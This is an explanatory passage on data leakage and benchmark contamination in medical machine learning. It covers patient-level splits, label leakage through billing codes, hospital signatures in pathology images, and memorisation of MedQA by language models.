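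Rumala then tested the models from both splits on 26 further people. Models from the first split scored 39% and those from the second 42%, although their cross-validation scores had differed by 30 points. Guessing would give 33%. Shared patients cannot explain why the second split's models fell from 67% to 42%. With only 26 people, the estimate is rough.

Preventing patient overlap between training and test data requires an identifier that stays the same across a patient's visits. If the files contain only scan or admission numbers, splitting by those numbers can still put different visits by the same patient in both sets.

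### Preparing the data before the split

Test data can leak into training before anyone splits the dataset. Suppose a team fills in missing lactate results with the average over all 5,000 of its patients, then sets 500 aside for testing. The training data now contains an average that includes the test patients. This improves the measured performance only slightly, because the averages over 4,500 and 5,000 patients hardly differ.

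Choosing the inputs on the full dataset is far more harmful. Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, described each young participant by how strongly activity in each pair of 268 brain regions rises and falls together, which gives 35,778 connections, and kept the 5% most useful for the prediction. If there were 500 participants and no connection had any real relation to the outcome, about 1,800 connections would still have a correlation with it beyond 0.09 in either direction by chance. If the researchers pick these using all 500 people, the correlations also hold on average among the 100 test people, because those people helped to produce them. Each connection is weak, but a model that adds up 1,800 of them can look moderately good. If the researchers pick using only the 400 training people,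 about as many connections qualify by chance, but their correlations average zero among the 100 test people.

Rosenblatt and colleagues found this pattern in real data, measuring success as the correlation between predicted and actual values. In a study of several hundred children and young adults, the correlation for attention problems was 0.01 when feature selection used only the training data and 0.48 when it used all participants. For a reasoning test it rose from 0.30 to 0.47, and for age, which brain scans predict well, only from 0.80 to 0.83. The largest of their four datasets, with almost 8,000 children, was the least affected. They also describe a 2017 article on predicting suicidal thoughts in young people, cited 254 times and now retracted. Its model lost its predictive power when other researchers removed this leak.

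Several other routes mattered much less in their experiments:

- **Relatives on both sides of the split** added at most 0.02 in the full datasets and 0.02 to 0.04 in a sample made up only of twins.
- **Correcting for differences between scanning sites** on the full data changed the correlation by 0.01 or less.
- **Removing the influence of other variables**, such as sex or head motion, on the full data lowered the correlation by up to 0.09, so a leak can also make a model look worse than it is.

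Copying a fifth of the participants, by contrast, raised the correlation for attention problems by 0.28. With samples of 100 people, the effects varied widely between samples. These results come from fairly simple statistical models, and Rosenblatt and colleagues expect neural networks to be more vulnerable because they can memorise individuals.

The effect of including test data when fitting a site correction depends on whether the test sites also appear in training. In random cross-validation every site contributes to training, so including the test people when fitting the correction adds little information. Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, held out one site at a time from a set of 871 people with and without autism. When the correction also used the held-out site's scans,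 AUROC rose by 0.031 for a random forest and by about 0.02 for a support vector machine, although the second gain could be due to chance. A graph neural network gained nothing. The comparison slightly overstates the effect of the leak, because the clean version left the held-out site's scans uncorrected.

Oversampling before the split is an easy mistake with rare diseases. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have the disease, and a team includes each of their records 19 times to match the 950 healthy ones, then splits the 1,900 records at random. Practically every diseased test record now has an exact copy in the training data, so a model that memorises finds nearly all of them, and its measured sensitivity is close to 1. The test set is also half diseased instead of 5%. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, the share of flagged patients who have the disease would be about 30% in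 the original group and 89% in the balanced one, so the balanced test set would overstate this share even without memorisation.

Augmentation, which adds flipped or slightly rotated copies of each image, causes the same leakage if it is done before the split. Rumala's network scored 81% when augmentation came first, against 67% with a clean split. In *Generalizability of Machine Learning Models*, Maleki, Ovens and colleagues (2022) treat oversampling, augmentation and feature selection before the split as violations of the same assumption, that test cases are independent of training cases. None of these steps causes leakage if the team applies it only to the training data.

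### Inputs that contain the answer

Even a perfect split does not prevent leakage if one of the inputs records the outcome. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, showed this with the diagnostic codes that American hospitals use for billing, which are finalised after the patient has left the hospital or died. They trained three standard models on 422,534 admissions in MIMIC-IV to predict death in hospital using only the codes from the same admission. No patient appeared in both training and test.

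The AUROCs were 0.976, 0.971 and 0.973, higher than those of published models that used many more inputs from the same database. The codes most strongly linked to death included cardiac arrest, brain death and "encounter for palliative care". A doctor who wants a warning on the first day would not have these codes. One model also relied on a code for a superficial injury to the cornea, perhaps because staff record such details only when a patient is otherwise doing well.

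Ramadan and colleagues then reviewed 100 highly cited prediction studies on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. Of the 92 that predicted an outcome within the same admission, 37 used that admission's codes as inputs, although the documentation of both databases contains a warning against it. Nobody retrained these models without the codes, so the effect on their results is unknown. The gain may have been small for models that used the codes mainly to identify long-standing conditions such as diabetes.

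Doctors know some diagnoses, such as a broken leg, when a patient arrives, but MIMIC provides only the final list, without times. The "present on admission" flag in American billing data doesn't solve this, because coders add it after they have assigned the codes. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time at which the record system stored each item. Codes from earlier admissions are usually safe. Diagnosis codes are also doubtful as outcomes. The tutorial *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* explains that coders sometimes enter a disease that the doctors only considered.

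The autism study by Ubaida and colleagues began as an audit of a pipeline that combined brain scans with two screening questionnaires and had a balanced accuracy of 0.999. In both questionnaires, the label depended only on whether the sum of the ten answers passed a cut-off. The model received those answers, so it could compute the label directly. Removing the questionnaires lowered balanced accuracy by 0.36, and closing the other leaks as well left it at 0.632. Images can also reveal the diagnosis, for example when a scan shows a treatment device in a patient who has already been diagnosed.

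### Training on later records than those tested

Suppose a patient was in hospital in 2012 and again in 2014. If the 2014 stay is in the training data and the 2012 stay is in the test data, a model that recognises the patient can use the later stay as evidence that they survived the first. Splitting the data by patient removes this leak, but a subtler leak from later years to earlier ones remains. If patients from 2008 to 2019 are divided at random, the model trains on some from 2018 and is tested on others from 2010, which no hospital could do because it can't train on future patients.

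*Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* describes how diagnoses in MIMIC-IV use version 9 of the international disease codes up to 2015 and version 10 afterwards. A model built in 2014 would have had to handle unfamiliar codes two years later. A random split puts both versions in the training data, so the test score doesn't reflect any loss of accuracy from the change. The same problem arises with new drugs, new laboratory tests and changes in who gets admitted.

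The remedy is to train on earlier patients and test on later ones. Ramadan and colleagues split admissions by date into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, and excluded patients from the validation and test sets if they also had an admission in the training set. Excluding these patients makes the test set healthier than the hospital's real patients, because people who keep coming back tend to be chronically ill. A team can instead keep them in the test set and remove their earlier stays from training. In MIMIC-IV, the time order is only approximate, because the database shifts each patient's dates by a different amount to protect privacy and gives the true period only to within about three years.

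### Whether the order of methods changes

Evidence is mixed on whether leakage raises every method's score equally. If it does, the best method would still score highest on leaked data.

*A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (Albzour, 2026) used a public set of 10,661 blood cell images from 73 people with and without leukaemia. Two classifiers worked on fixed image features. With a random split, LightGBM scored an AUROC of 0.920 and a support vector machine scored 0.916. When each person's cells were kept together, the scores fell to 0.880 and 0.878, so leakage had added about 0.04 to both. On 28 further people from the same collection, the support vector machine led by 0.781 to 0.744, so LightGBM's small lead under either split meant little. Albzour expects leakage to raise scores more for networks that adapt their features during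 training, but did not test them with a random split, so the ranking of all five methods in the benchmark cannot be compared between the two splits.

Hou, He and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *MalariaNet*. The standard public malaria set has 27,558 images of single blood cells from only about 200 slides, and researchers nearly always split it by cell, even though cells from one slide share staining, lighting and focus. Hou and colleagues trained eight networks, including their own MalariaNet, under both kinds of split.

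| Network | Accuracy (rank), split by cell | Accuracy (rank), split by slide |
|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNetV2 | 97.58% (1) | 96.56% (2) |
| MobileNetV3-Small | 97.37% (2) | 96.13% (4) |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 97.22% (3) | 96.75% (1) |
| MalariaNet | 97.06% (4) | 95.61% (7) |
| MobileNetV2 | 96.90% (5) | 96.51% (3) |
| Tiny-MobileNetV2 | 96.69% (6) | 95.83% (6) |
| SingleStream | 96.28% (7) | 95.37% (8) |
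| ResNet-18 | 96.15% (8) | 95.90% (5) |

Every network lost accuracy, and seven of the eight changed rank. But the scores under the split by slide varied by 0.4 to 1.2 points between training runs, about as much as most of the gaps in the table. Retraining alone could have changed the ranking, so this is weak evidence that leakage changed it.

With a split by cell, each of MalariaNet's special components seemed to add between 0.37 and 0.78 points. Researchers use gains of this kind to justify a design. With a split by slide, the gains ranged from −0.08 to 0.24 points, well within the noise. Another variant had seemed to improve accuracy on a second malaria dataset by 7.0 points, and an earlier version of the paper had presented it as a contribution. After training with a split by slide, the gain was 1.8 points, and results varied by more than 5 points between runs. Hou and colleagues attribute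 the original result to leakage, but with three runs per model, part of it may have been chance.

The ranking of the networks also changed in the brain MRI experiment. On ADNI, the ResNet-18 came second with a split by person and first with a split by slice. On the Versilia data, the network that did worst by person, at 43%, did best by slice, at 98%, though the scores by person were all around chance and came from 34 people. Leakage rewards memorisation, so it should favour whichever method memorises best, and readers cannot tell from the published scores how much each method gained.

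### How to split a dataset

The hospital team from the earlier example, with 5,000 patients and several X-rays each, could proceed as follows.

1. Fix the moment at which the model makes its prediction. Find out when the record system stored each input, and drop everything stored later.
2. Decide what has to be new. For a claim about new patients, the unit is the patient. For a claim about new hospitals, it is the hospital. Cells from one slide stay together.
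3. Give each patient one identifier across all visits, and search for copies of the same image under different names. Without identifiers a patient-level split is impossible. *BrainFusionNet*, for example, reports 98.9% accuracy on a brain tumour collection that lacks them, and that figure cannot support a claim about new patients.
4. Assign the patients, not the images, to the three parts, with a similar share of disease in each. For a claim about future patients, assign them by date.
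5. Check by program that no identifier appears in two parts, then put the test part away.
6. Work out averages for missing values, scaling, site corrections and the choice of inputs on the training part alone, and apply them unchanged to the rest. Oversample and augment only the training part. In cross-validation, repeat all of this for every fold.
7. Choose the settings and the threshold on the validation part, and run the final model on the test part once.
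8. Shuffle the labels between patients, so that each patient's images still share one label, and repeat the whole run from step 6. The AUROC should be close to 0.5.

The last step is to run the random-label experiment as a routine check. It detects shared patients, copied records and inputs chosen using the full data. It doesn't detect inputs that contain the answer, such as a code for brain death, because the code no longer matches the label after shuffling. It can also be inconclusive. When Tampu and colleagues tried a version of it on Kermany's leaking split, the result suggested a leak but did not reach the usual significance threshold (p = 0.071). They think the method needs more research.

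Splitting by patient lowers the estimate and also makes it less certain, because its precision now depends more on the number of patients than on the number of images. Albzour's best network had an AUROC of about 0.88 on 1,867 cells, but the cells came from 28 people, and the 95% interval ran from 0.77 to 0.93.

### The same faults in private data

These kinds of leakage can also occur in private data. The largest gain from leakage that Yagis and colleagues measured, 55 points, was on Versilia, a private dataset from an Italian hospital, and readers know about it only because the researchers had access to the data and chose to check. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that private hospital data have outcome leakage at least as often as MIMIC does, because private data are usually less well documented, but they say they have no evidence for this.

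When data are public, outsiders can find leakage. Rosenblatt and colleagues describe a prominent preprint on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays in which images of the same patients appeared in both the training and test sets. A reader noticed, and the next version corrected the error. Reading the paper is often not enough to find leakage. In a Princeton University project, Kapoor and Narayanan found it in four well-known studies that predicted civil wars. None of the errors was visible in the text, so they had to work through the code and the data.

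Nobody outside the hospital can do that for the team's 0.91. The team can still run the shuffled-label check on its own X-rays and publish the result, since an AUROC near 0.5 discloses no patient information. To judge whether an input contains the answer, outsiders would need a list of the inputs and when each one entered the record. The hospital can also publish that list without releasing any records.

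## Overlap between public datasets and with pretraining data

Public datasets often contain parts of one another, so a team that splits its own data correctly can still test its model on images from the training set. People repost a dataset under a new name, sometimes after resizing the images or dropping the patient identifiers. Others merge several datasets into a larger one. Many teams build new datasets from the same few open sources, since few hospitals release images that anyone may redistribute.

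Brain tumour MRI has all of these problems. The most widely used collection, which Masoud Nickparvar posted on the data-sharing site Kaggle, has 5,600 training images and 1,600 test images, each showing one of three tumour types or no tumour. Nickparvar assembled it from three older sets: the 3,064 slices from 233 patients mentioned earlier and the Kaggle sets SARTAJ and Br35H. SARTAJ is still available separately, so a team can train on Nickparvar's collection, test on SARTAJ and report external validation, even though the collection includes images from SARTAJ.

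### Copies, shared patients and shared sources

*Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* audits these collections for copies of the same scan, different slices from the same patient, and signs that an image's origin reveals its label.

To find copies, they shrank every image to 64 × 64 grey pixels, subtracted the image's average brightness from each pixel and scaled the result to a fixed length. Multiplying two such images pixel by pixel and adding up the products gives their correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match. A copy still matches after its brightness or contrast changes. For example, pixels with values 10, 20 and 30 have a correlation of 1 with pixels of 50, 70 and 90. A test image counted as a near-twin if its correlation with any training image was at least 0.98.

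By this criterion, 460 of the 1,600 test images in Nickparvar's collection (28.8%) had a near-twin in the training part. None was an identical file, so a simple file comparison would have missed them all. In SARTAJ, 22.3% of the test images were identical to a training file and 65.7% had a near-twin. Raising the threshold to 0.995 made little difference, leaving 432 of the 460. The criterion found no near-twins in a public set of children's chest X-rays used as a control. A perceptual hash, a common tool that reduces each image to a short code, flagged 93% of the test images in the same control set, because chests in the same pose look alike at that level of detail.

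The overlap between datasets was even larger. Nickparvar's collection contained 82.9% of SARTAJ's images, nearly all as identical files, and 48.6% of the images in Navoneel, a 253-image Kaggle set that researchers often use as a second dataset. Removing the shared images left 559 of SARTAJ's 3,264 images and 130 of Navoneel's for an external test.

Shared patients were harder to find because the Kaggle sets have no patient identifiers. The original release of the 3,064 slices includes them, so the researchers matched test images to it by the same correlation and copied the identifiers. They could trace only 201 of Nickparvar's 1,600 test images, and 192 of those (the 95.5% reported earlier) had another slice from the same patient in training. The matching probably missed many images, because only 98 of the 400 glioma test images matched, although Nickparvar's documentation gives this release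 as their source. With 13 slices per patient on average and a split by image, the unmatched glioma images probably share patients with the training set too.

An image's source can reveal its label because Nickparvar took the images without tumours from one source and those with tumours from others. To measure this, the researchers trained a model only on file properties, such as size in bytes, pixel dimensions and JPEG compression settings. It separated tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy of 0.959 on the official test set. The best of nine image-recognition networks reached 0.989, and the widely used ResNet-50 reached 0.967.

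The networks receive only pixels, which the researchers resized to a fixed grid, and not the file headers. But resizing, compression and differences in brightness leave traces in the pixels, and a network can learn to associate those traces with a label. The 0.959 therefore measures how much the source reveals about the label, but it doesn't prove that any network used this information. A network that scores 0.97 on this benchmark may have learned to recognise tumours or where the files came from.

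The control shows that a header model's high score is a warning only if the model also scores well on the test set. On the chest X-rays, the header model scored 0.992 on held-out training images but 0.496, or chance, on the official test images.

### Why a stable score does not clear the benchmark

The researchers trained each of the nine networks three times on the official training set, then tested them on all 1,600 test images, the 1,140 without a near-twin, and the 559 SARTAJ images not in Nickparvar's collection. The scores are balanced accuracies over the four classes.

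| Network | All test images | Without near-twins | Remaining SARTAJ images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.891 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.948 | 0.949 | 0.903 |
| Swin-T | 0.948 | 0.948 | 0.935 |
| VGG-16 | 0.945 | 0.946 | 0.933 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.942 | 0.944 | 0.893 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.912 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.874 | 0.894 | 0.830 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.862 | 0.882 | 0.924 |
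| Small custom network | 0.589 | 0.622 | 0.491 |

Removing the near-twins raised the average score by 0.009, mostly because of the three weakest networks. If the networks had memorised the near-twins, their scores should have fallen. For example, a network that got every near-twin right from memory and 93% of the other images right would have an accuracy of 0.2875 × 1 + 0.7125 × 0.93 = 0.95 on all images and 0.93 without the near-twins.

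One possible explanation is that the near-duplicates are harder than the other images, which would hide the benefit of having seen them. The researchers tested this with two models, one biomedical and one general-purpose, that had not been trained on any of these collections. The biomedical model scored 0.035 higher on the near-duplicates than on the rest and the general-purpose one scored 0.101 lower, so the check was inconclusive. Another explanation is that 12 passes through the training data, with random cropping and flipping, were too few for the networks to memorise individual scans. Clues about the source may also make the task so easy that memorising adds nothing.

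The audit's experiment can't support its conclusion that memorisation does not drive the scores. Many of the 1,140 remaining images probably have neighbouring slices from the same patient in training. If recognising the patient helps, it helps on those images as well as on the near-twins, so the score stays the same when the near-twins are removed. Clues about the source also remain in both groups. A team that deletes the duplicates and sees no change has therefore learned only that those copies did not raise its score. To measure the effect of shared patients, the researchers would have had to retrain the networks on a patient-level split, as Yagis and colleagues did for Alzheimer's disease, where the scores fell by about 30 points.

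On the remaining SARTAJ images, the networks scored 0.030 lower on average. Only ResNet-18 scored higher there, although the paper's text reports that three networks did. ConvNeXt-T fell from first to seventh in the ranking, and ResNet-18 rose from eighth to third. These results are weak evidence about the networks, because the SARTAJ scores of Swin-T and EfficientNet-B0 varied by more than 0.07 between training runs, while the top seven networks were within 0.044 of each other. SARTAJ's glioma labels also contain known errors.

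The average loss of 0.030 probably understates the loss at a new hospital. The 559 images come from a collection that supplied part of the training data, so they may share patients and processing with the training images. Training in the other direction gave much worse results. Six networks trained to detect tumours on the 253 Navoneel images had an average balanced accuracy of 0.745 on held-out images from that set, 0.673 on Nickparvar's test split and 0.565 on the remaining SARTAJ images. However, these scores also reflect the small number of training images.

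A header-only model takes minutes to run and needs no special hardware. It is a more informative check than removing duplicates for teams that use a merged public collection, because it would have exposed the main problem here before anyone trained a network.

### Pathology benchmarks from one archive

Many pathology datasets come from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive of tumour slides and patient data from many hospitals in the United States and abroad. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (Zhang, Kang et al., 2026) examines models that give text answers to questions about a slide. Developers train these models on slides paired with questions and answers, and test them on question sets that other teams built from the same archive. They often call the test "zero-shot", meaning the model was not trained on that benchmark.

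TCGA makes the overlap easy to count. In the slide name TCGA-BH-A0BS-01Z-00-DX1, "BH" is the hospital or other institution that supplied the tissue, "A0BS" is the patient, and the rest identifies the slide. Zhang and colleagues used these codes to calculate two ratios for each pair of training and test sets:

- case overlap = test patients who also appear in training ÷ all test patients
- site overlap = test sites that also appear in training ÷ all test sites

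If a test set has 50 patients from 10 sites, and the training set includes 46 of those patients and all 10 sites, the case overlap is 92% and the site overlap is 100%. Site overlap counts each site equally, regardless of how many patients it contributed.

They compared eight training sets with four test sets. A training set called WSI-Bench contained 92.3% of the patients in one popular question set, SlideBench-VQA-TCGA, and all of the patients in another, WSI-VQA. It also shared 83.1% of the patients in its own test part. The headline range of 92.3% to 100% describes some of the worst pairs, and others had no patients in common at all. But keeping patients apart did not keep sites apart:

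| Training set | Test set | Case overlap | Site overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSI-VQA, training part | WSI-VQA, test part | 0% | 100% |
| SlideInstruction++ | SlideBench-VQA-TCGA | 0% | 85.5% |
| SlideInstruction++ | WSI-VQA, test part | 66.3% | 94.7% |
| SlideInstruction+ | SlideBench-VQA-TCGA | 0% | 11.0% |

WSI-VQA correctly splits its data by patient, so its result can support a claim about new patients at the same hospitals but provides little evidence about new hospitals.

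Zhang and colleagues estimated how much shared patients raise the score by testing WSI-LLaVA, a published model trained on WSI-Bench, on SlideBench-VQA-TCGA. Only some of the benchmark's patients were in the training data, so the researchers could compare the model's accuracy on the two groups. In all four subsets they report, accuracy was higher on patients the model had trained on, by 3.4 to 7.5 percentage points.

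These gaps are too uncertain to show how large the effect is. The largest is on questions about microscopic features, where the model correctly answered 71.8% of 78 questions on familiar patients and 64.3% (9) of 14 questions on new ones. One more correct answer on the new patients would have nearly closed the gap. In the largest subset, with 325 questions on familiar patients and 58 on new ones, the gap is 3.8 points, with a 95% interval from about −10 to 17. Zhang and colleagues rely on all four gaps being in the same direction, but the gaps are not four separate pieces of evidence because the subsets share questions (the endometrial cancer questions are also in the combined endometrial and colon cancer subset).

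They also point out that the highest published scores occur on benchmarks with the most overlap. For example, MLLM-HWSI scored 89.6% on SlideBench-VQA-TCGA with a case overlap of 92.3%. However, SlideChat scored 81.2% on the same benchmark with no case overlap, and PathGen-LLaVA scored only 46.5% with 94.3% overlap. Model design and training also affect scores, and comparing published scores cannot separate their effects from the effect of overlap. The counts of shared patients are reliable and show that these tests were not "zero-shot" in any useful sense. How much the scores would fall on new patients is unknown.

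Zhang and colleagues argue that TCGA's broad coverage of cancers does not make up for overlap, because hospitals need a model that copes with unfamiliar scanners, stains and patients, and a test on familiar slides cannot show whether it does. They also argue that checking for overlap is practical, since a team doesn't need to remove every duplicate from millions of image-text pairs and only has to compare the training set's identifiers with those of a few hundred or thousand test slides. This is convincing for TCGA, but the check works only if the identifiers are still attached. It misses slides that someone has cut into small images and reposted without names, so the measured overlap is a minimum.

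### Site signatures and splitting by site

Shared hospitals matter because laboratories use different staining procedures, staining fluids and scanners, which leave a site signature in the slide images. In 2021 Howard and colleagues showed that a model could use image features to identify which hospital supplied a TCGA slide, with an AUROC of up to 0.998. Zech and colleagues had already found that X-ray models could detect hospital-specific traces.

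A hospital's signature raises a model's score when the hospital is related to the label. Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 100 lung cancer slides, 90 of them of one subtype, and hospitals C and D each supply 100 slides, 80 of them of the other subtype. A model that recognises only the hospital and predicts its more common subtype is right on 340 of the 400 slides, or 85%. It would score about the same on a random test sample from these hospitals, although it uses no information about the cancer itself.

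De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested whether newer models still pick up these signatures in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. Developers pretrain a foundation model on a large general collection of data and then adapt it to many tasks. The model turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, on which researchers can train a simple classifier. The study used 2,000 small images from TCGA slides, covering five cancer types and five centres. Simple classifiers trained on the embeddings from each of ten foundation models predicted the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy, compared with 69% to 83% for the cancer type.

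They also calculated a robustness index. For every image, they found the 50 images with the most similar embeddings, counted how many had the same cancer type, and divided this by the number from the same centre. A value below 1 means that the embedding groups images more by centre than by cancer type. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2, and Phikon-v2 scored lowest, at 0.74.

Part of this could come from recognising individual slides, because each slide supplied ten images. In *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) used nine prostate biopsies from nine patients at one hospital, and a classifier identified the right slide from embeddings 81% to 90% of the time, against 11% by chance. But slide recognition cannot explain another result from de Jong and colleagues. When a classifier chose the wrong cancer type, they checked the similar images that had led to the error, which had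 to come from other slides because each slide has only one cancer type. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones came from the same centre as the misclassified image, against 20% by chance, so the hospital's signature was causing errors.

A strong signature does not always mean a worse classifier. Ebbert and Della Corte trained classifiers to grade prostate tissue. The classifiers' accuracy was 72% to 80% when training and test images came from the same slide and 47% to 60% on a slide not used in training. HistoEncoder, whose embeddings identified the slide most accurately, also had the highest accuracy on new slides. Virchow2, the most robust model in the other study, tied for the lowest. The test used only nine slides, but it suggests that an embedding can contain both the signature and useful information about disease, and that the training data determine which one a classifier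 uses.

As a remedy, Howard and colleagues proposed preserved-site splitting, which assigns each hospital entirely to the training or test part while keeping the mix of labels similar in both. In the lung cancer example, the team could train on hospitals A and C and test on B and D. The model that uses only the hospital would then have no information about B or D and would on average do no better than chance. The real classifier's score would probably fall too, and the size of the fall would indicate how much of its earlier score came from recognizing hospitals.

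With only four hospitals, the result of this split depends heavily on which two are in the test set, so the team should repeat it with different assignments and report the spread. If a single hospital supplied all the slides of one subtype, no assignment can separate the effect of the hospital from that of the disease. The split also applies only to the classifier. Phikon's developers pretrained it on TCGA images, which may include images from the hospitals held out for testing. This pretraining uses no diagnoses, so it can't leak labels, but it can make the test hospitals' images easier to process than those of a truly new hospital. Zhang and colleagues left pretraining out of their audit because developers often don't publish their pretraining data. They recommend testing on slides from sites outside all the major public training sets, which rules out TCGA.

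### Language models and undisclosed training text

Overlap is a worse problem for language models, because their developers train them on huge amounts of internet text and rarely disclose it. Many copies of MedQA, a public set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, are online. A model may have been trained on a question together with its answer, and outsiders cannot check this without the training text.

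Researchers therefore test whether a model can reproduce benchmark text. They give it the first half of a test question and check whether it completes the rest word for word, or they hide one of the wrong answer options and ask the model to fill it in. On MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, GPT-4 recovered the exact hidden option 57% of the time. Success on these tests is good evidence that a model has seen the text, but failure proves little, since a model can learn the answer to a question without being able to recite the question.

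*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) ran a harder version of this test on 12 models, using 2,576 medical questions from MedQA and two other exam sets. Each model saw only the four answer options and had to write the question. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether the written question matched the original. The two best models, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, succeeded on 26.8% and 25.9% of the questions, and the worst succeeded on 9.3%.

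On average, the models chose the right option for 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct from the answer options and 81.0% of those they couldn't. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options and asked for a free answer, the figures were 62.9% and 48.4%. Memorisation would produce these gaps, but so would differences in difficulty, because an easy question is also easier to guess from its options. If the options are four antibiotics, for instance, a knowledgeable model can invent a plausible question about an infection. The accepted reconstructions contained only 18.5% of the original questions' words on average, against 10.9% for the rejected ones, which suggests that many of the accepted ones were guesses about the topic, not recitations.

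The models could not reconstruct most of the questions they answered correctly, and Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that familiarity raises scores slightly but does not account for them. That is reasonable for average scores, but a slight increase could still change the order of the best models. Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna both scored 94.7% on MedQA, and the next two models scored 94.4% and 94.0%. If a model answered ten more of the 1,273 questions correctly because it had memorised them, its score would rise by 0.8 points, which is more than the difference between first and fourth place.

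### What a perfect score on MedQA shows

In September 2026 OpenEvidence, a company whose medical search tool many American doctors use, announced Darwin, the model with the perfect MedQA score that Bruce reported. On the kind of knowledge that MedQA tests, Darwin has surpassed the human expert baseline of 87% and OpenAI's o1, which had scored 96.0% by January 2025 according to *MedXpertQA* (2025).

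A perfect score on MedQA is odd because some of its questions appear to have no good answer. For *Medmarks* (2026), a practising physician reviewed samples from several medical benchmarks and found MedQA questions that depend on a photograph or a summary that is missing from the text. The annotators for *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) also removed a MedQA question because its figure was missing. The 12 main models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested all missed the same 12 MedQA questions. Across their four benchmarks, there were 107 questions that every model missed, and on 94 of those at least eight models gave the same "wrong" answer. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the official answer wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107.

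Suppose five MedQA test questions cannot be answered from their text, and a model narrows each to two options and guesses between them. Its chance of getting all five right is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. A model trained on the official answers would get them right every time. A perfect score doesn't prove that Darwin was trained on them, because the remaining text may contain enough hints, and a stronger model could work out why an answer that looks doubtful is correct. But a perfect score is somewhat more likely if the answers were in the training data, so it is poor evidence against contamination.

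OpenEvidence had objected to MedQA on these grounds a few months earlier. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, July 2026) described a study in which general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic outperformed OpenEvidence's earlier product on MedQA and another benchmark. The study's reviewers warned that the general models may have been trained on the answers, and OpenEvidence's co-founder, Daniel Nadler, complained of an "obvious data contamination issue". The objection was fair, but it applies equally to Darwin unless the company can show that MedQA was not in its training data. The researchers responded to the reviewers by adding 100 questions based on real queries from doctors and having blinded physicians judge the answers. Two outside experts whom Spichak interviewed found this the most compelling part of the study.

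Even without contamination, a MedQA score measures how well a model chooses among four options. Without the options, the 12 models' average accuracy on the three exam sets fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. This drop probably overstates the models' weakness, because some questions, such as one asking for "the true statement" about a child's molar, make no sense without their options. Still, clinicians don't choose from four listed diagnoses when they see a patient, and removing the options widened the gap between the smaller and larger models from 10.1 to 13.4 points.

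Harder benchmarks measure the leading models better. Darwin scored 72.8% on MedXpertQA, a set of specialist-level questions, and 82.7% on HealthBench Professional, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*. These scores leave room for later models to do better, but MedXpertQA has been public since January 2025, so newer models may have trained on it as well. The most direct protection is to test on questions written after the developer finished collecting the training text.

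MedQA remains useful for choosing among weaker models. The six smaller models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested scored between 67.5% and 94.0%, and a hospital could run several of them on its own computers. Contamination could explain a gap of one or two points between these models, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 26 points.

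## Testing on a hospital's own records

A hospital's own records avoid much of this overlap. Most have never been online, so a model trained on internet data won't have been trained on them. They also include the poor photographs, inked slides and very sick patients that makers of public datasets tend to leave out. These are both reasons to take the invented hospital team's 0.91 seriously. But whoever builds the test still has to choose the patients, the proportion who have the disease and the source of the labels, and these choices can make a private test as artificial as a public one.

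### Slides that no model had trained on

*Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* (Neidlinger, El Nahhas and colleagues, 2025) compares 19 pathology foundation models on eight test cohorts that none of them had trained on. Four of these cohorts came from CPTAC, a public American collection, and four from Europe: DACHS (a German study of colorectal cancer), Kiel, Bern and the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Five more cohorts, used only for training, came from TCGA, another public American collection. Together, the 13 cohorts contained 9,528 slides from 6,818 patients with lung, colorectal, stomach or breast cancer.

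Of the 31 tasks, five concerned the tumour's appearance, such as telling two types of lung cancer apart; 19 concerned biomarkers, such as gene mutations; and seven concerned the patient's outlook, such as whether the cancer had reached the lymph nodes. For each of the 19 models and each task, the researchers turned the TCGA slides into embeddings and trained five classifiers on them, leaving out a different fifth of the patients each time. They then ran all 2,945 classifiers on the outside slides.

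The two best models, CONCH and Virchow2, had a mean AUROC of 0.71 over all tasks, and the lowest-ranked model had 0.64. By task type, the best mean was 0.77 for tissue appearance, 0.73 for biomarkers and 0.63 for patient outlook. The low average mostly reflects the choice of tasks, since nobody knows whether some of the mutations change how the tissue looks. It doesn't mean that a model loses 0.2 in AUROC when it moves from public to private slides.

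The order of the top two is also uncertain. On the 29 tasks with two classes, CONCH was significantly better than Virchow2 on five and significantly worse on six. Some tasks were small because the researchers required only ten patients per class. With ten patients in one class and 200 in the other, the 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.71 runs from about 0.53 to 0.89. *PathBench* (2025) also compared 19 models on private slides from 8,549 patients at 10 hospitals, and Virchow2 and H-Optimus-1 did best overall. Virchow2 is therefore near the top on two separate private collections. H-Optimus-1 was not in the other study, which tested an earlier version that scored 0.68.

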